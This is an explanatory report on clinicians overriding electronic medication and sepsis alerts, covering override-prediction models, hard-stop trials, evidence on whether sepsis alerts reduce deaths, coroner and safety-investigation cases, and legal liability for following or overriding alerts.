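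*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) tested whether a hospital could use these reasons to find bad alerts. In its intensive care units, clinicians could choose one of six reasons or give none. They chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%). Reviewers examined the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or interactions:

| Alert type | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Appropriate overrides |
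|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

Some of the reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts did help identify faulty ones. One patient's seafood allergy was recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. But a hospital that deleted interaction alerts because doctors called them inaccurate would have removed 15 valid warnings. The reviewers counted a warning as valid if the interaction put the patient at risk, however rare the harm, so some of the doctors may have meant that the risk was too small to matter.

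Clinicians corrected the allergy list in only one of the 48 allergy cases, so the same false warning could appear for the next doctor. With the hospital's previous software, a doctor who gave the reason that the patient didn't have the allergy was immediately offered the option to delete the entry. Asking for a reason seems most useful when the answer leads to a correction.

### Hard stops

A hard stop blocks the order until the clinician changes it or gets permission. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a nearly complete hard stop for inpatients at two Philadelphia hospitals. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) gives a fuller account of the trial.

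The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking both drugs makes bleeding much more likely. Clinicians who tried to prescribe the second drug saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could bypass the alert by telephoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

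The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them residents, to the hard stop or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. They counted it as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (or orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |

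After adjustment, the odds of reordering the drug were 88% lower with the hard stop. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, but the two groups still differed at the end.

The trial also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The reviewers found no infections or clots caused by these delays. Even so, the ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, about six months after it began. The board had initially doubted whether denying the control group the alert was ethical.

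The hard-stop alerts involved only 52 patients, and about one in 13 of them had treatment delayed. Nobody counted how many bleeds the hard stop prevented, so it may have done more good than harm. But the measure of success didn't separate clinicians who found a safer antibiotic from those who gave up on a drug the patient needed, so at least some of the delayed treatments would probably have counted as successes.

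Hard stops make more sense when delay does little harm. Horng and colleagues describe one by Procop and colleagues that required doctors to phone the laboratory before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors phoned to override only 3% of these alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Patients can usually wait for a repeat blood test, but an emergency patient with a serious infection may not be able to wait for a pharmacist to answer.

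### Models that predict which alerts clinicians will override

A hospital can also train a model on its log of past alerts to estimate the chance that a clinician will override a new one, using details such as the drug, the patient and the prescriber. The software then hides any alert for which that chance exceeds a cut-off, say 95%. Clinicians see far fewer alerts, and the hospital doesn't have to review thousands of rules by hand.

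The weakness is that the model learns what clinicians do, which isn't always what they should do. Suppose a warning that an antibiotic dose is too high for the patient's kidneys has fired 1,000 times:

| Patients | Alerts | Correct alerts | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidney function | 900 | 0 | 891 | 99% |
| Poor kidney function | 100 | 20 | 97 | 97% |

Clinicians followed only three of the 20 correct alerts and wrongly dismissed the other 17. Both override rates are above 95%, so the filter hides all 1,000 alerts. It scores very well on accuracy because it predicted an override every time and was right in 988 cases. But it also hides the correct alerts for all 20 patients, including the three whose doctors would have acted on them.

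If the hospital had trained the model on expert reviewers' judgments instead, it would have learned that 20% of the alerts for patients with poor kidney function were correct. It could then have hidden the first group of alerts and kept the second. But training on expert judgments takes much more work, and experts can disagree as much as the Seoul reviewers did.

Models of past behaviour can also generate alerts. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, trained models on the records of heart surgery patients and flagged decisions that were unusual for a patient in that condition. Experts judged 25% to 66% of the alerts correct, with the highest share for the most unusual decisions. Even the lowest share is far better than the 7% in Seoul's selected sample. But such a model won't flag a mistake that most doctors make, because it looks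 like normal practice in the data.

### Using overrides to train the software

Singh and colleagues want software to learn from overrides in a more discriminating way. Their 2026 proposal resembles the method that developers use to train language models on people's choices between two answers. When a clinician rejects recommendation r and does a′ instead, the model treats this as evidence that a′ was better. In simplified form:

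P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)])

R is the value the model gives to each action for this patient, and σ turns the result into a probability. κ is the clinician's estimated skill in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The weight β rises with κ, so the model learns more from skilled clinicians. It learns nothing about the recommendation from an override due to lack of time. It responds to an override due to lack of skill mainly by offering the clinician more help.

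The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which software stops giving correct advice because many clinicians find it hard to carry out. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians reject a heart failure drug because they aren't confident about starting it. As a rough illustration, if the decisions were votes and each of the 15 skilled clinicians who accept the advice counted double, the advice would still lose by 35 to 30. If each counted triple, it would win by 45 to 35. The protection therefore depends on the size of the weights.

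The software also has to estimate how skilled each clinician is, which it does partly from how well the clinician's decisions match its own model. The paper acknowledges that this is circular, because a clinician who correctly rejects bad advice could look unskilled. The safeguard is to check the trained model against patient outcomes and reject it if the actions it rates highest go with worse outcomes. Skilled clinicians may also share a bad habit, which the weighting would amplify, so the paper recommends comparing the model with guidelines and other hospitals.

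Alert filters can have a "no-self-correction problem". Once the software stops showing a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept it, so no one can tell from the data that hiding it was a mistake. The proposed remedy is to occasionally show some low-ranked recommendations again, test them on cases set aside for this, and track what the software has stopped recommending.

Showing doctors a random sample of the hidden alerts would help only if the sample were large enough. In the kidney example, a 5% sample would bring back 50 alerts, of which one on average would be correct. If the doctor dismissed that one too, the doctor's responses could not be used to correct the filter, so experts would have to review the sample.

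This method has not yet been tested. It was designed for chronic care, where the same clinicians see the same patients for months, and its check against outcomes would be much weaker in an emergency department.

### Why a lower override rate is a poor target

A hospital can lower its override rate by improving its alerts, by hiding useful ones, or by making refusal so tiresome that clinicians give in. Suppose 100 of a department's 1,000 alerts are relevant, and its clinicians follow half of those and about 2% of the rest. These invented figures show what different changes might do:

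| Change | Alerts shown | Relevant alerts followed | Irrelevant alerts followed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 93% |
| Hide 800 irrelevant alerts | 200 | 50 | 2 | 74% |
| Hide 800 irrelevant and 40 relevant alerts | 160 | 30 | 2 | 80% |
| Make refusal harder | 1,000 | 70 | 450 | 48% |

All three changes lower the override rate. Hiding only irrelevant alerts saves clinicians work without losing any useful alerts, but if 40 relevant alerts are hidden as well, 20 fewer patients benefit. Making alerts harder to refuse gives by far the lowest rate and helps 20 more patients, but it also leads clinicians to change 430 more orders for no good reason.

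Measuring the resulting care, including any delays or unnecessary treatment, would distinguish these changes. Rochester tracked both the number of alerts and the share of patients with precautions, which dropped from 23% to 14% with the two-symptom rule. If it had counted only alerts, the rule would have looked like a success.

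## What overriding does to patients

Rochester could see within weeks whether its new order form led to more precautions. It is much harder to find out whether overriding alerts injures or kills patients, and people often treat three separate questions as one: whether patients do better in hospitals that have alerts, whether a patient comes to harm when a clinician overrides a particular alert, and whether clinicians who have overridden hundreds of false alerts then miss a true one. The answers can differ, because an alert system could save lives overall even if some overrides were fatal, and staff at a hospital where nearly every override is sensible could still miss a true alert.

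### Why comparing overridden and accepted alerts misleads

Clinicians choose which alerts to override, so patients whose alerts they overrode already differed from patients whose alerts they followed. Simply comparing the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of overriding.

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 drug alerts, 800 for robust patients and 200 for frail ones. If the doctor follows the alert, a robust patient has a 1% risk of injury and a frail patient has a 10% risk. Overriding the alert adds two percentage points to either risk. Doctors are more careful with frail patients, so they override 40% of their alerts and 95% of the alerts for robust patients.

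| | Robust patients | Frail patients | Injured | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert overridden | 760 | 80 | about 32 | 3.9% |
| Alert followed | 40 | 120 | about 12 | 7.8% |

Overriding appears to halve the risk of injury, although it raises the risk for every patient.

The bias can also make overriding look worse than it is. At Johns Hopkins, doctors tended to dismiss sepsis alerts for patients with a confusing mix of illnesses, which probably explains part of the higher death rate after unconfirmed alerts. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, adds that hospitals with engaged staff and good sepsis procedures may both confirm alerts faster and treat patients better.

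Expert review avoids this comparison, but reviewers have to imagine what would have happened if the doctor had followed the alert. They often know how the patient fared, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. In Colorado, reviewers found no preventable injuries from overridden opioid alerts, though the sample was too small to rule them out.

Researchers could randomly make some alerts harder to dismiss, for instance by adding a phone call, since it would be unethical to tell doctors to override alerts at random. Suppose doctors override 60% of ordinary sepsis alerts and 40% of those with a call, and the death rates among all patients in the two groups are 12% and 11%. Overriding falls by 20 percentage points and deaths by one, which implies that each avoided override lowers that patient's risk of death by five points (1 divided by 0.20). This estimate holds only if the call has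 no other effect, such as speeding up treatment that the doctor would have given anyway.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 12% to 11%, a trial would need about 16,000 patients with sepsis in each group. Clinicians at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals evaluated alerts for about 7,600 such patients in two years, so a trial there would take more than eight years.

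Testing whether useless alerts make clinicians miss true ones requires a different kind of trial. A hospital could hide useless alerts from a random half of its clinicians, then compare how both halves respond to the same useful ones. The existing evidence is less direct. Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them, and a study in Seoul found that doctors overrode more alerts after about a year. Neither study linked the change in behaviour to patient injuries.

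### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

The best-studied question is whether having alerts helps patients, at least for sepsis. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies of 19,580 emergency patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). If 15 in 100 patients would have died without alerts, about 12 would die with them.

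The benefit would be large if the alerts caused it. But only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial, the Cleveland study of Epic's model. The rest were observational, and many compared patients before and after a hospital introduced its alert. Most of the hospitals also changed what staff did after an alert, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may have affected the results. Ten of the 22 systems weren't electronic, and some of those relied on staff announcing a suspected case to the department.

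The gain in speed also seems too small to explain the size of the benefit. Patients in the alert groups got antibiotics about a third of a standard deviation sooner, or roughly 40 minutes if treatment times have a standard deviation of two hours. If each hour of delay raises deaths by the estimated 4%, that would cut deaths by only about 3%. A 19% cut would require antibiotics more than five hours sooner. Alerts may help in other ways, such as by prompting fluids, but much of the difference probably comes from something else. The largest study in the pool, with 5,796 patients, found that a computerised alert increased lactate testing without reducing deaths.

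Only the electronic group had a statistically significant fall in deaths, but that isn't enough to show that electronic alerts did better than the others, as Kim and colleagues conclude. The risk ratios were 0.78 and 0.86, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

An earlier analysis by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, shows how much study design matters. It pooled 36 studies from emergency departments, wards and intensive care, including six randomised trials.

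| Studies | Risk ratio for death with alerts (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, emergency departments, nearly all observational | 0.81 (0.71–0.91) |
| Kim and colleagues, electronic alerts only | 0.78 (0.67–0.92) |
| Zhang and colleagues, observational studies | 0.69 (0.59–0.80) |
| Zhang and colleagues, randomised trials | 0.85 (0.61–1.17) |

The six randomised trials found a smaller benefit that could be due to chance. Their interval runs from 39% fewer deaths to 17% more and easily includes Kim's estimate, so they don't show that alerts are useless. Only one of the six, the Cleveland trial already mentioned, took place in an emergency department.

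Zhang's team also combined the two kinds of evidence by starting with the observational result and adjusting it with the trial results. The estimate moved only from 0.69 to 0.71 because the trials were small, so any bias in the observational studies carried over into the combined figure. *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis*, a 2019 review by Joshi and colleagues, found no significant effect on deaths, even after the reviewers added a study in which sepsis deaths had fallen by 60%.

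### The randomised trial in Thailand

The other randomised trial in an emergency department tested a machine-learning alert at a large Thai hospital. It was cluster-randomised, meaning the researchers assigned groups of patients, not individuals, to care with or without the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, gives the results for 256 patients with sepsis in the alert group and 318 in the comparison group.

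| | With the alert | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within one hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Median time from triage to antibiotics | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |

One more patient in every 12 got antibiotics within an hour, but the median time fell by only four minutes. Both can be true because many patients were close to the one-hour mark. Treating a patient at 58 minutes instead of 62 adds to the number treated within an hour, but those four minutes would hardly affect the patient's chance of survival.

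The share of patients who waited longer than three hours may matter more. It was 11% without the alert and 5.5% with it. A warning could save these patients a lot of time, but there were only about 35 of them in one group and 14 in the other, so a trial of this size could not show whether the alert saved any of their lives.

The Thai doctors were already quick, which left the software little to improve. The gain was larger in Cleveland, where patients had waited much longer. A hospital deciding whether to install a sepsis alert should probably look first at its longest patient waits.

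### A sepsis prompt that nobody completed

Individual cases can show how an ignored warning leads to harm, but not how often. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, described one such case in *Sepsis* (2025). The patient was Lorna, a retired yoga teacher whose daughters asked that the report use her first name.

Lorna arrived at an emergency department on 5 July 2024 with severe abdominal pain and a very fast heartbeat. The ambulance crew suggested sepsis. The emergency team considered it, but her blood tests showed no sign of infection, so they suspected a clot in the lung and planned a scan. The next morning she moved to an assessment unit to wait for the scan.

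The hospital used NEWS2, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. At noon, staff recorded Lorna's score as 4, leaving out two points for the oxygen she was receiving. The correct score of 6 would have required a call to a doctor and hourly checks. Nobody checked her vital signs again until 15:22, when her blood pressure was 75/40 and her score was 8. A doctor reviewed her remotely and ordered fluids. A nurse had written on paper that Lorna was drowsy and sweaty, but the doctor couldn't see the paper notes. The doctor later told the investigators that those details would have suggested something much more serious.

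Blood results that arrived during her scan suggested kidney damage, and the scan found no clot. At 18:47 her score was 9. A doctor saw her, suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics, which she received 40 minutes later. She died the next day.

The software had prompted staff to complete a sepsis screen every time it registered a high score, but they didn't complete one until treatment had begun. This was a case of not using the screen rather than overriding an alert.

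Part of the problem was that healthcare assistants usually took the measurements, but only registered nurses could open the screen on the handheld device. An assistant got a message to tell the nurse and consider sepsis. The nurse, who was looking after up to eight patients, then had to find time to go through the screen.

The first question on the screen was whether the patient had signs or symptoms of infection. Nurses were reluctant to answer before a doctor had diagnosed one. "Can I say 'yes'?" one asked. Some thought of the screen as a "doctor thing". Their reluctance delayed the use of a tool meant to raise suspicion of infection until someone already suspected it.

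It isn't clear that completing the screen would have saved her. At 15:22 the blood results weren't available and a clot was still possible, so a nurse could reasonably have answered no. HSSIB doesn't assess whether deaths were preventable. But about four hours passed between the first score of 8 and the antibiotics, and a completed screen might have brought a senior doctor to the bedside sooner.

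Lorna's unit was probably not unusual in leaving prompts unanswered. CHFT's *Bite sized learning sepsis screening tool must always be used*, a notice from an NHS trust in northern England, warns staff that they were "frequently" bypassing the trust's electronic sepsis screen. It doesn't report what happened to the patients.

### Alarms that sounded for nine minutes

The clearest official link between alarm fatigue and a death in an emergency department involves bedside monitors, not decision support. *Lucy Phelan* (Reid, 2026), a coroner's report, describes a 49-year-old woman who was taken by ambulance to the Alexandra Hospital in Redditch in May 2025. Her heart and breathing stopped while she was attached to a monitor in the resuscitation bay. No one responded to the alarms for about nine minutes, and doctors couldn't revive her. The inquest concluded that she died of complications from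 taking prescribed medication with alcohol, and that neglect contributed.

Reid heard evidence that staff in a busy department find it increasingly hard to respond to the many alarms. The report singles out a setting called latching, which keeps an alarm sounding after the problem has ended, until somebody acknowledges it at the monitor. If a new problem starts in the meantime, staff can't hear any difference.

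This failure differs from fatigue because even a fully alert nurse couldn't have told a new alarm from an old one by its sound. Latching also means that if the same problem recurs before anyone has acknowledged the first alarm, the monitor doesn't list it again, so an investigator who counts alarms afterwards will find too few.

The hospital trust has since switched latching off in its emergency departments. NHS England (2026) replied that alarm fatigue is a recognised phenomenon, but said it was still checking Reid's statement that the manufacturer no longer recommends latching in emergency departments. It referred the matter to the medical devices regulator.

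The case makes it more plausible that clinicians can miss a true alert among false ones. It can't show how often this happens with decision-support software, or whether somebody would have come to the bedside if there had been fewer earlier alarms.

### Deaths in which nobody overrode an alert

In many of the documented cases, the problem was a missing warning. Tracey Farndon came to a Birmingham emergency department in April 2023 with blood pressure so low that staff couldn't measure it. Because a NEWS2 score requires a blood pressure reading, nobody calculated one (Hunt, 2024, *Tracey Farndon*). The department was overwhelmed with patients, and staff didn't check her again for about five hours. She died of sepsis that morning.

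Emily Harkleroad, 31, died of a lung clot after delays at a Durham emergency department in 2022, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the inquest. Clinicians there had complained that a newly installed record system didn't let them quickly identify the sickest patients. *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that a woman died of a paracetamol overdose in hospital and that NHS England suggested switching off prescribing alerts may have contributed. Hospitals take this risk when they remove alerts to reduce fatigue.

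The best-known American example is the country's first Ebola diagnosis. In September 2014 Thomas Eric Duncan, who had recently arrived from Liberia, went to a Dallas emergency department with a fever and abdominal pain. A nurse recorded that he had come from Africa. The doctor sent him home with antibiotics. He returned by ambulance two days later, much sicker, and died on 8 October. Two nurses who treated him caught the virus and survived.

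The hospital first blamed its software for not showing doctors the nurse's note, then withdrew that explanation and said the travel history had been available to them. Either way, no alert appeared, so there was none to override. The crucial travel history was in the record, but nothing connected it to the fever. An interruptive alert might have helped, but if the hospital had shown one for every feverish traveller before 2014, almost all would have been false alarms.

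Cases like these can't show whether absent alerts are more dangerous than overridden ones, because an inquest can easily establish that a department lacked a tool but may find no trace of a dismissed prompt. *Thomas Doyle* (Irvine, 2023) reports that a hospital missed three opportunities to begin its sepsis checks on a 90-year-old man. The hospital's records were so poor that the inquest struggled to establish whether staff had considered infection at all, and the report doesn't mention whether software had prompted them.

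Investigations also begin with a bad outcome. If staff dismiss 10,000 prompts in a year and one patient dies as a result, the inquest examines only that dismissal. HSSIB's *Patient safety issues associated with electronic patient record (EPR) systems* (2025) found issues with record systems in 63 of 112 investigations. HSSIB chose which incidents to investigate, so this figure doesn't show how common such problems are among patients.

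News stories are even more selective. In December 2026 the Israeli site ynet published Hadar's *הרופא סירב לבדוק את מה שצ'אט GPT הציע* ("The doctor refused to check what ChatGPT suggested"), about a 37-year-old man who did CrossFit and had severe pain around his ribs. Over four days, staff at an urgent care centre, a clinic and a Tel Aviv emergency department told him it was probably muscular. ChatGPT repeatedly suggested ruling out a lung clot, and doctors at Rambam eventually found one. He recovered. The news doesn't cover people whose chatbot suggested a clot when they had a pulled muscle. In Boston, scans that doctors ordered against the software's advice found a clot only 4.2% of the time, so checking every such suggestion would produce many clear scans.

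### What obeying false alerts costs

Following an alert can also harm patients. Kshatri lists unnecessary reassessments, overuse of broad-spectrum antibiotics and time taken from other patients in a crowded department. Kim and colleagues call for research on overprescribing, which the studies of the Johns Hopkins and San Diego sepsis alerts didn't measure.

By a rough calculation, alerts from Epic's newer model could help about five patients in every 1,000 visits. At one cut-off, the model flagged 21.2% of visits at Mass General Brigham, and 11.4% of those alerts were true. That makes about 24 true alerts and 188 false ones per 1,000 visits. The estimate assumes that about a fifth of the patients with true alerts would otherwise have received antibiotics late, as in the first Michigan study.

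Suppose also that the alert gets these patients antibiotics five hours sooner, that their risk of death would otherwise have been 15%, and that each hour saved lowers that risk by 4% in relative terms. The alert would then prevent about one death in every 7,000 visits. If doctors gave antibiotics after a quarter of the false alerts, they would also give about 330 unnecessary courses over those 7,000 visits.

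Many doctors would accept that trade, especially if they stopped most of the courses the next day when tests came back clear. But antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and severe bowel infections, and overuse makes bacteria resistant. If the alert brought treatment forward by one hour instead of five, more than 1,500 patients would get needless courses for each death prevented. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm therefore depends on facts that hospitals seldom report, especially how many patients with true alerts would otherwise have waited a long time for treatment.

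Fluids carry a more immediate risk. Scientific American described an emergency nurse in Nevada who was told to give a patient intravenous fluids because of a sepsis alert. He had noticed her dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys couldn't clear the extra fluid and it might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

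The nurse probably protected the patient, but had to defy a superior to do so, and a less experienced colleague might have given in. The alert may have been correct about sepsis, but the danger came from treating a warning about a diagnosis as an order for a particular treatment. Hospitals that push for high compliance make this mistake more likely, and it wouldn't appear in their figures because the log would show an accepted alert.

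### Liability for overriding or following an alert

Clinicians often mention lawsuits when they explain how they respond to alerts, as some did at Duke and in New York. Courts have decided few cases whose outcome depended on an overridden alert, so most of the law comes from general negligence rules.

Overriding a correct alert isn't negligent in itself. A patient who sues generally has to prove that the clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury. In England, a doctor usually meets the standard if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their view has a logical basis. A doctor could therefore point out that colleagues override 96% of similar alerts. That argument would be weaker if the doctor had closed the alert without reading it, because doing so may not be defensible even if it is common. The log would show when the doctor closed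 the alert, but perhaps not what else was happening at the time.

Causation is often the harder part to prove. Suppose a doctor's override delays antibiotics by four hours and raises a patient's risk of death from 20% to 23%. Of 100 such patients, 23 would die, but only about three of those deaths would be due to the delay. English courts ask whether the delay more likely than not caused the death, and 3 in 23 is far below that threshold. Some American states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, so a doctor there could owe a substantial sum for an override that would cost nothing in England.

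The *Norma Campbell Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) records a coroner's finding that a 59-year-old London woman would probably have survived if emergency staff had monitored her and escalated her care as guidelines required. However, coroners in England don't decide civil liability, and their findings of "neglect" are not judgments against a particular clinician.

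A doctor who follows a wrong alert can't just blame the software. In response to the paracetamol death, NHS England and the Royal Pharmaceutical Society stressed that prescribing alerts don't replace clinicians' professional responsibility. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that American law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor is fairly safe from liability when giving standard care, even if the software recommended something better, but takes a risk by following unusual advice.

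Jurors may be more sympathetic to doctors who follow unusual advice from an AI system. Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested this in 2021 by giving about 2,000 American adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably. When it had recommended unusual care, they didn't judge doctors who rejected the advice more favourably. The participants read short stories and didn't hear lawyers or expert witnesses, so real juries could decide differently.

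Hospitals and software companies may share the blame, especially when an alert goes to the wrong person. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *William Stockil*, a non-emergency case, a coroner heard that a Surrey hospital's alerts about a drug course ending could all go to staff who couldn't prescribe. Oracle (2024), which supplied the software, replied that it had found no defect and that the system was working as designed and configured with the hospital trust. If both statements are correct, a doctor could be accused of ignoring a warning that the system had shown only to someone else.
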